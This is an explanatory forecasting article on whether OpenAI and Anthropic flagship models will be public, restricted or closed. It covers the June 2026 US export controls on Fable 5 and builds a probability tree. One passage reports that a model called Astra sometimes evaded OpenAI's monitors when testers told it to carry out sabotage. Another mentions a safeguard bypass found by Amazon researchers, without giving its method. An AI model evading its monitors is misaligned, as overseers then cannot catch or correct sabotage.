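In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The main measure would be pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the correct token number *i*, the loss over *N* tokens is

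*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options.

OpenAI published this measure for 13 models, tested on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. At the newer rate, models could reach a limit much sooner than the older trend suggests.

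On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed shared limits. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

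Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan shared the company's loss figures and offered to work on common measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A lab at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning and release them as usual.

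Whether limits would produce closed models depends on what they cover. If they cover training, a lab would have no finished model past the limit to keep in-house, and the draft question would resolve as "no announcement". If they cover release instead, the lab could finish a model and use it internally while it works on the safeguards. That model would be closed, and it might be very useful for research.

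Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because it was less likely to break safety rules in the company's other tests. Under a strict monitoring limit, a similar model might have to stay in-house.

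For a release expected in early 2027, the proposals probably justify raising the chance of a closed model by only a percentage point or two. A published number, a named inspector and a second lab's signature would justify a much larger increase.

### Public signals before a release

Judging by the releases of 2025 and 2026, the following signals are in rough order of usefulness, with the best first.

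1. Written release plans. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra would be available "soon", and launched it two days later. These plans can mislead people who read them too broadly. Anthropic's statement that it would not open Mythos Preview to everyone, for example, did not rule out a public model of the same class.

2. Approved-user programmes. A company that is recruiting security teams or biomedical researchers is probably preparing a restricted version of something. The public may still get another version at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, and 12 days later GPT-6.2 Astra went straight to paying customers.

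3. Safety warnings. OpenAI's post of 7 August told forecasters nearly four weeks ahead that Astra was powerful and that its release would need stronger safeguards. Someone who took "critical" to mean "too dangerous to release" would have made a bad forecast.

4. System cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. They give the best detail on what each version can do, but they often arrive too late. Astra's came out with the model. A card doesn't prove that the public has access either, since OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 during the restricted preview.

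5. Leaked product pages. The leaked draft about Mythos revealed the model 12 days before Anthropic announced it. A leak is good evidence that a model exists and weaker evidence about who will get it, because the company can still change the plan. It can also change the name: the public version of Mythos 5 turned out to be Fable 5.

6. Executives' remarks. Altman's promise of an open-weight model in 2025 was right about the tier, but the model came later than he first said. Remarks about how powerful a model is help even less. At Astra's launch Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," which gave no hint of whether their readers could use the model that week.

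## Judging whether a government will limit access

A government can override a developer's chosen access tier. The US government did so twice in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners. The public could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within three weeks of each intervention. Foreign organisations that wanted the less restricted Mythos models waited longer.

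### The June 2026 episode

Before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower way around the safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about it. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises other reporting, reports that officials then checked the finding with the National Security Agency (NSA) and urged Anthropic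 to withdraw the model voluntarily. By its account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that this was a "bad decision", and the government imposed export controls shortly afterwards.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, quotes from it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

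Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but cited laws on technology that a hostile military's intelligence services could use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass was serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026).

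Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could find without any bypass. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

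If those tests are right, the danger in Amazon's report can't fully explain the order. Politics is another possible explanation, since the administration had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness on national security. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising its models as dangerous.

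The government's motive matters for forecasts about other companies, because an OpenAI model would face little risk of similar controls if the government was punishing Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for such controls on comparable models. Ten days later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Punishment therefore can't fully explain the government's actions, although it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

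OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On the same day, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days.

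Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

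Fortune (2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, which fits the official account of why the government lifted them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets also credited industry complaints and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, but no official confirmed this.

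GPT-5.6 was still in limited preview when Fable 5 returned. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the launch date late on 7 July and released the model two days later, as planned. Stan reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks.

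### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

US export controls apply to technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer on a work visa, that counts as exporting the design to France. The rule doesn't apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

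A chip designer can comply with this rule because it knows whom it employs, but an AI company knows much less about its users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that AI companies typically ask users for an email address but not their nationality. Users can also hide their location with ordinary software, and an American can forward the model's answers to anyone.

Business customers make the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a company may have built the model into its own tools, which foreign employees, contractors or customers use. The developer might see one American account without knowing who is behind each request. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic had no time to build checks.

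The government's order was a jurisdictional restriction, but in effect it moved Fable 5 from general availability to closed. Mythos 5 had few customers, all vetted, so the government could approve organisations one at a time, including their foreign staff. A nationality rule is therefore likely to shut down a mass-market model completely, at least at first, but it may only shorten a restricted model's customer list.

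This could change if developers learn to check nationality reliably, because a company could then keep serving Americans under a similar order. The draft question would resolve as restricted access, since the model would be sold only in the United States. If a developer starts checking passports for ordinary accounts, forecasters should move some probability from closed to restricted in any scenario with an export order.

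### Whether using a model counts as an export

Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the government sends to one company to require a licence for a particular export. One department can use such a letter to remove a model from the market in an afternoon, because it takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that the letter also doesn't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications involve.

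The government acted quickly despite a questionable legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, to restrict people from every country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, but people who use Fable 5 only get answers to their questions and never see the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has stated that potential access to technology is not a release.

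The department could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export definition, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a chatbot a controlled release.

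Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. This could justify blocking those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the model's safeguards don't work, which the two sides disputed. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

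Legal challenges began quickly but didn't get far before the controls ended. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in a letter to the Commerce Department (2026) what evidence and criteria the department had used, and whether it had held other models to the same standard. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. For a question that resolves within 30 days, a forecaster should expect negotiation to end a restriction long before a court does. A weak legal basis matters more when a restriction lasts for months or a developer is willing to fight it.

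Export law also has an exception for software that is already widely available, and released copies cannot be recalled. A government that wants to stop an open-weight release therefore has to act before the weights are published. A developer that announces the release weeks in advance, as Meta did in August 2026, gives officials a chance to do so.

### Orders and requests

OpenAI was never under a legal order. It described the GPT-5.6 preview as a voluntary step taken at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had no choice. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

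Other evidence makes the request look less optional. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without approval. The government had also just imposed controls on Anthropic after Amodei declined to withdraw a model. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

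A forecaster can combine the two routes:

P(limited) = P(request) × [P(company agrees) + P(company refuses) × P(order, if it refuses)].

Suppose the chance of a request is 15%, the chance that the company agrees is 80%, and the chance of an order after a refusal is 50%. The chance that the model is limited is then 13.5%. Raising the chance of an order to 100% increases this only to 15%, while doubling the chance of a request doubles the result to 27%. Studying when officials make requests is therefore more useful than studying what happens after a refusal. The formula leaves out orders that come without a request, which are possible but haven't happened so far.

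The distinction also affects how questions resolve. The question "Who can use GPT-5.6 on 30 June?" had a clear answer, but people would have argued over "Will the US government block GPT-5.6?" because OpenAI limited the model at the government's request and the White House denied having any say.

### Review arrangements after the episode

The US government began building a review system before it intervened against Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements between CAISI and the major American developers. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* notes that CAISI had no permanent legal authority from Congress. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework.

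Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

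Under the order's text, the 30 days run until the developer releases the model to partners, though news reports often describe them as ending at public release. If a model spends 30 days with the government and then two weeks with partners, the public gets it 44 days after the developer was ready to share it.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence. A forecaster therefore can't take "voluntary" to mean that the government won't require a licence.

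The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies that met officials on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

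Government officials gained influence over who gets restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their security programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and withheld it from the institute, although it said it was working with the US government to add foreign partners.

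None of this visibly delayed the public versions of later flagships. Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra all went straight to the public, and Axios attributes the August delay of GPT-6 Astra to OpenAI's own safety testing.

The word "visibly" matters because the framework moves the review to before the announcement. In June the public could see that GPT-5.6 was waiting. If the government now takes 30 days to test a model the public hasn't heard of, the delay looks like an ordinary gap between releases. That delay would still affect a question about release by a fixed date, but not one about access 30 days after the announcement. Forecasters should therefore allow for government review mainly in questions with fixed dates, particularly for models with strong hacking abilities.

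### Limits in Europe and China

Limits on access in Europe have usually come from companies deciding to launch later or not at all. Google opened its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the European Union. OpenAI launched its Sora video generator in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU or Britain until the end of February 2025. Meta made the weights of Llama 3.2's image-reading models available to most of the world, but the licence gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there.

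Regulators have sometimes acted directly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. The authority could limit its order to one country because OpenAI only needed to block users by location, without establishing their nationality, though people could get around the block.

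The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply, so the request works more like an order.

A missing EU launch wouldn't change the answer to the draft question, which requires availability at home and in most of the developer's other markets. It would change the answer to a question that names the EU, for which the American base rates are a poor guide. For that question, the forecaster should count how often the developer has launched late in Europe and for what kinds of product, since image, voice and video tools have had more trouble there than text-only models.

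American developers also keep lists of countries where they sell. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China and began blocking developers' connections from there in July 2024. These lists apply to nearly every model and change slowly, so an official launch of the next OpenAI or Anthropic flagship in China is very unlikely. But a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the lists about whether that flagship will be public or restricted elsewhere.

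China's own rules mostly concern services inside the country. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many also need a security assessment and registration before launch. These requirements can delay a chatbot's launch in China without preventing its developer from publishing the model's weights abroad.

The Chinese government could also restrict model weights by adding them to its list of controlled exports. It added content-recommendation technology to the list in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so no general ban was in force then.

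If Beijing started discouraging open releases, outsiders might struggle to notice, because a private instruction to withhold a model's weights would look the same as a commercial decision like Alibaba's to sell Qwen3-Max only as a service. Several Chinese developers ceasing to publish weights at once would be better evidence of government pressure than one doing so. Such pressure would affect all of them together, so treating each company's next release as independent would understate the chance that none of them publishes weights.

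### Warning time, duration and frequency

The June interventions gave the public almost no warning, and all of them eased within three weeks.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Order | Order | Request |
| Public warning | None | None | One day |
| Access before | Everyone | Vetted partners | Nobody outside OpenAI and its testers |
| First wider access | After 19 days, for everyone | After 14 days, for listed US organisations | After 13 days, for everyone |
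| Public notice of that change | One day | None | Two days |

One early clue was a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, which a well-known figure posted on X on 10 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). But people post jailbreaks of most new models, and governments had never withdrawn a model over one. The companies knew more than the public. For example, OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before the preview. A forecaster without inside information therefore has to include the risk in advance, because the model may already be offline when the news arrives.

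Once a restriction starts, the negotiations are more informative. Altman told staff on 25 June that he hoped for a public release a couple of weeks later, and the release came two weeks later. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, the first working day after the order. Talks about specific fixes suggest a short restriction, because the developer has something to offer. A dispute about whether the developer can be trusted at all would probably last longer.

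Italy's ChatGPT block is the third case in which a public product returned within a month. In each case the company made changes and the government could present the outcome as a success. A similar restriction on a commercially important model would probably end within about a month, but three cases are too few to rule out a long one. For example, if the government had evidence that the model had been used in a large attack, a new classifier might not be enough to end the restriction.

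A government can also reverse a restriction only in part. When Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, and in September it launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only. A question about whether the government will "lift restrictions" needs to specify which model version and which users it covers.

It is much harder to estimate how often governments will do this. The same officials issued June's orders and requests within two weeks, in response to the same fear, so they are closer to one episode than several. If such episodes happen at random at a steady rate, a rate as low as one every 20 years would still produce at least one in a given year 5% of the time, and a rate as high as 4.7 a year would produce no more than one 5% of the time. Those two rates imply a 0.4% and a 32% chance of at least one episode in the next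 30 days.

Counting launches narrows the range a little. OpenAI and Anthropic have released four flagships since GPT-5.6 became public, and the government didn't visibly hold up the public version of any of them. The rule of succession, a standard method for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each kind, which gives a 1 in 6 chance that the government will visibly hold up the next flagship. The US government has intervened against public models twice, and neither intervention kept the model from the public on the 30th day after its announcement. The same rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next intervention would. Multiplying the two gives about a 4% chance that the government will keep the next flagship from the public on that day.

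That 4% is a reasonable starting point for the chance that government action keeps the next OpenAI or Anthropic flagship from general availability on day 30. For launch day or the following week, the figure should be closer to the full 1 in 6. Both should be higher for a model with a large jump in hacking ability and lower for one only slightly better than models already on sale. If news breaks that officials have asked for a delay, the launch-day figure should rise to well above 80%, given how the companies have responded so far.

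## Combining the evidence into a probability

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a forecaster wants to know who will be able to use OpenAI's next flagship model 30 days after its announcement. The earlier draft question covers models announced in the first half of 2027, and its possible answers are open weights, general availability, restricted access, closed and no announcement.

### Starting from small counts

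Of the seven OpenAI and Anthropic flagships counted earlier, six were generally available on day 30 and one was restricted. Using these frequencies as probabilities gives 86% for general availability, 14% for restricted access, and 0% each for open weights and closed. The zeros are a mistake because seven launches are too few to rule out an outcome, and no later evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

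Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, used above for government interventions, avoids this. If an outcome occurred *s* times in *n* cases, its chance of occurring next time is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The rule first treats every rate *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It then weights each rate by how probable it makes the data, *pˢ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and averages the rates using those weights. For general availability, 6 of 7 becomes 7/9, or 78%.

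With *m* possible outcomes, the rule becomes (*nᵢ* + 1)/(*n* + *m*), where *nᵢ* is the number of times outcome *i* occurred. An announced model has four possible outcomes, so general availability gets 7/11 (64%), restricted access gets 2/11 (18%), and open weights and closed get 1/11 (9%) each. General availability drops from 78% to 64% on the same data because the rule now adds three imaginary failures instead of one. Splitting restricted access into two categories would lower the probability of general availability again. The 9% for open weights is far too high, because both companies have withheld the weights of every flagship in the count.

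A gentler version adds one imaginary case in total, split equally among the four outcomes. This gives 78% for general availability, 16% for restricted access and 3% for each of the others, a more sensible starting point.

Laplace's rule is meant for someone who knows only the counts and the possible outcomes. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understands the motion of the planets should be much more confident. Forecasters also have information about OpenAI beyond the seven data points, though they know less about it than astronomers know about the sun.

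### Splitting the forecast into a tree

An outcome tree breaks the forecast into three smaller questions about what happens after the announcement: whether the company restricts the model at first, whether a government intervenes, and, if either happens, whether access widens within 30 days. The table gives a probability for each step.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces no qualifying model | 5% | Illustrative judgment |
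| OpenAI publishes the weights, if it announces a model | 1% | Illustrative judgment |
| OpenAI restricts access at first (*r*) | 30% | 2 of 8 launches, with Laplace's rule |
| The government intervenes (*g*) | 1 in 6 | 0 of 4 launches, with Laplace's rule |
| A government restriction ends by day 30 (*a*) | 75% | 2 of 2 interventions, with Laplace's rule |
| A company restriction ends by day 30 (*w*) | 60% | Waiting times, explained below |

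OpenAI's last four flagships came out 64, 69 and 75 days apart, so a six-month gap would be unusual. Most of the 5% comes from the chance of a long safety pause or a new model that fails the question's benchmark test.

Amazon is the one clear case of a company starting to publish the weights of its best model, in a record covering ten developers and about 19 developer-years. That is roughly a 2.6% chance per developer in six months. Amazon's model was about six months behind the best closed-weight models, so Amazon gave up less than OpenAI would, and a 1% chance over six months seems more reasonable for OpenAI.

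The 30% comes from eight of the nine flagships from March to November 2026. It leaves out GPT-5.6, which OpenAI restricted at the government's request, because that case belongs to the next step. The companies restricted two of the eight on their own initiative, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and Laplace's rule turns 2 of 8 into 30%. Each company restricted one of its four models, so pooling the companies does little harm here. Astra is a borderline case because it opened after only a day.

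### How long restrictions last

The last step in the table needs an estimate of how quickly companies open restricted models. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, offers a simple method. Suppose a restricted model's hazard rate λ stays the same throughout its wait. Then

P(widened by day *t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

The maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is the number of openings divided by the total days waited across all models. A completed wait of *t* days has likelihood λe^(−λ*t*). A censored wait has likelihood e^(−λ*t*), because the forecaster knows only that it has lasted at least *t* days. With *d* openings in *T* total days, the product of these likelihoods is λᵈe^(−λ*T*), which is highest when λ = *d*/*T*. A model that has not yet opened lowers the estimate because it adds days but no openings.

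Three waits from 2026 give a quick estimate of how soon access widens. Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 opened after 13 days, and Fable 5 came back 19 days after its suspension. That is 3 openings in 95 days of waiting, and at that rate the chance of access widening within 30 days is 61%. Mythos 5 had been restricted for 179 days by 5 December. Including it as a censored case gives 3 openings in 274 days, which lowers the chance to 28%.

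Neither figure can be used as it stands. The 61% combines three different kinds of event. The 63 days ended with the release of a related model with safeguards, and Mythos Preview itself never opened. The 13 days were a government review. The 19 days passed before Anthropic restored access to a model it had already released, so they don't measure a first opening.

The 28% also mixes two definitions of a public version. If Fable 5 counts as the public version of Mythos Preview, it must also count as that of Mythos 5, whose underlying model it shares. Mythos 5 then had no wait and shouldn't be in the calculation. If only a public release of the restricted model itself counts, Mythos 5 belongs in the calculation, but Mythos Preview has been waiting for 242 days instead of 63.

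The table applies each definition consistently.

| What counts as an opening | Waits in days (+ means still waiting) | Openings / total days | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any public version | 63, 13, 1 | 3 / 77 | 69% |
| Any public version, company restrictions only | 63, 1 | 2 / 64 | 61% |
| The same model | 13, 1, 242+, 179+, 95+, 26+ | 2 / 556 | 10% |

Any version of the model counts under the draft question, and the tree handles government restrictions separately, so the second row applies. It happens to match the 61% from the quick estimate, and the tree rounds it to 60%. Two openings are very little data, though, and a standard 90% interval for the hazard rate gives probabilities from 15% to 89%.

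The cause of a restriction matters because company and government restrictions end for different reasons. A company opens a model when it thinks the safeguards are ready, while a government lifts a restriction when its officials are satisfied. More safety researchers at Anthropic might therefore shorten a company restriction without shortening a government one.

The constant hazard rate is also doubtful. At a rate of 2 in 64 days, a model has only a 3% chance of opening after a single day, as Astra did. GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 also never had the same daily chance of opening to everyone, and the difference was visible in the companies' plans at launch. When the GPT-5.6 preview began, Axios reported that OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week and that the government supported a broad release unless testing raised concerns. For Mythos 5, Axios quoted an Anthropic product manager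 who had no clear timeline even for admitting more vetted users.

Mixing quick and slow cases makes the hazard rate seem to fall over time. Suppose half of all restricted models have a hazard rate of 10% a day and the other half 0.5% a day. About 54% will open in the first 30 days. Nearly all the models still restricted after that are slow ones, so only 18% of the remaining models will open in the next 30 days. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would expect 54% of them to open.

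In the same-model row, the constant-rate formula spreads two openings over 556 days and gives a 10% chance of opening within 30 days, but both openings came within the first two weeks. The Kaplan–Meier method, which handles censored cases without assuming a constant rate, multiplies together the shares of models that remain restricted after each opening. Six models were still restricted just before the first opening and five just before the second, so this method gives 1 − (5/6 × 4/5), or 33%.

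News can also make the hazard rate jump. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that a week before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it was working as quickly as possible on such a release. After that statement, a forecaster should have put the chance of an opening within 30 days well above 61%.

### Multiplying along the branches

The next table assumes that OpenAI announces a model and withholds its weights. Each branch's probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. When both the company and the government restrict the model, both restrictions have to end. If they end independently, the chance of that is 45% (60% × 75%).

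| OpenAI first offers it to | Government | Chance of branch | Generally available on day 30 | Restricted | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Stays out | 58.3% | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | Intervenes | 11.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Selected users | Stays out | 25.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Selected users | Intervenes | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Total | | 100% | 84.3% | 12.9% | 2.7% |

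Small differences in the sums come from rounding. The split between restricted and closed is illustrative. In the second row the split is even, because one of the two interventions in June 2026 closed a public model and the other led to a restricted preview. In the last two rows, a tenth of the models that haven't opened are closed. The first row leaves out the small chance that OpenAI withdraws a model on its own.

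To get the final forecast, the forecaster multiplies these totals by 0.95 × 0.99, the chance that OpenAI announces a model and withholds its weights.

| Outcome on day 30 | Probability |
|---|---|
| General availability | 79% |
| Restricted access | 12% |
| No announcement | 5% |
| Closed | 3% |
| Open weights | 1% |

These add up to 100%. If they didn't, the forecaster would have left out a branch or counted one twice.

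If OpenAI announces a model, the tree gives general availability an 83% chance, close to the 86% from the simple count. The agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent confirmation, because both figures rely mostly on the same launches. Market prices can provide another check if the contract's rules match the question.

The calculation for general availability also fits on one line:

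P(general availability) = 0.95 × 0.99 × [1 − *r*(1 − *w*)] × [1 − *g*(1 − *a*)].

The first bracket is the chance that no company restriction remains on day 30, and the second is the same for government restrictions. Multiplying them assumes the two are independent, which is probably wrong, because a model that is unusually good at hacking is more likely to worry both OpenAI and the government.

The classification of Astra hardly affects the result. If its one-day wait was an ordinary rollout, companies restricted only one of eight flagships, and *r* falls to 20%. But the only remaining wait is then Mythos Preview's 63 days, so *w* falls to 38%. The two changes almost cancel out, and the probability of general availability stays at 79%.

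### Updating on a safety warning

Suppose that in February 2027 OpenAI warns that its next model needs stronger safeguards before launch, as it did for Astra in August 2026. Bayes' rule shows how much this should change the forecast. In odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the warning if OpenAI will restrict the model at first, divided by the probability of seeing it if OpenAI will release the model to everyone. A ratio of 1 means the warning carries no information.

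The 2026 record gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. Of the two flagships that companies restricted on their own initiative, one (Astra) came after such a warning. On a strict reading, none of the six released straight to the public did. Laplace's rule puts the probability of a prior warning at 50% for the restricted models and 12.5% for the public ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

The old probability of a restriction was 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 12 to 7, or 63%. Putting 63% into the tree lowers the probability of general availability on day 30 from 79% to 67% and raises that of restricted access from 12% to 23%. The warning roughly doubles the chance that OpenAI restricts the model at first, but the public will probably still have it a month later.

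The likelihood ratio of 4 depends heavily on how one launch is classified. If Anthropic's April statement that it needed better safeguards counts as a warning about Fable 5, then one of the six public launches also followed a warning. The ratio then drops to 2, the chance of an initial restriction is 46%, and the chance of general availability is 73%.

A warning can also lose its value as it becomes routine. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). If all its successors reach it too, the rating will no longer help predict which of them OpenAI will restrict.

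Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If they update on OpenAI's warning and then apply the ratio of 4 again after reading a news article about it, the chance of an initial restriction rises to 87% without any new information. They can also update too little. The same warning might mean the safeguards will take longer, which would lower *w* too. If *w* fell from 60% to 45%, the chance of general availability would drop to 59% instead of 67%.

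### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The range is a 90% interval for the four inputs based on counts or waits, and a judgment for the other two.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company restriction ends by day 30 | 60% | 15% to 89% | 67% to 87% |
| OpenAI restricts access at first | 30% | 10% to 55% | 87% to 70% |
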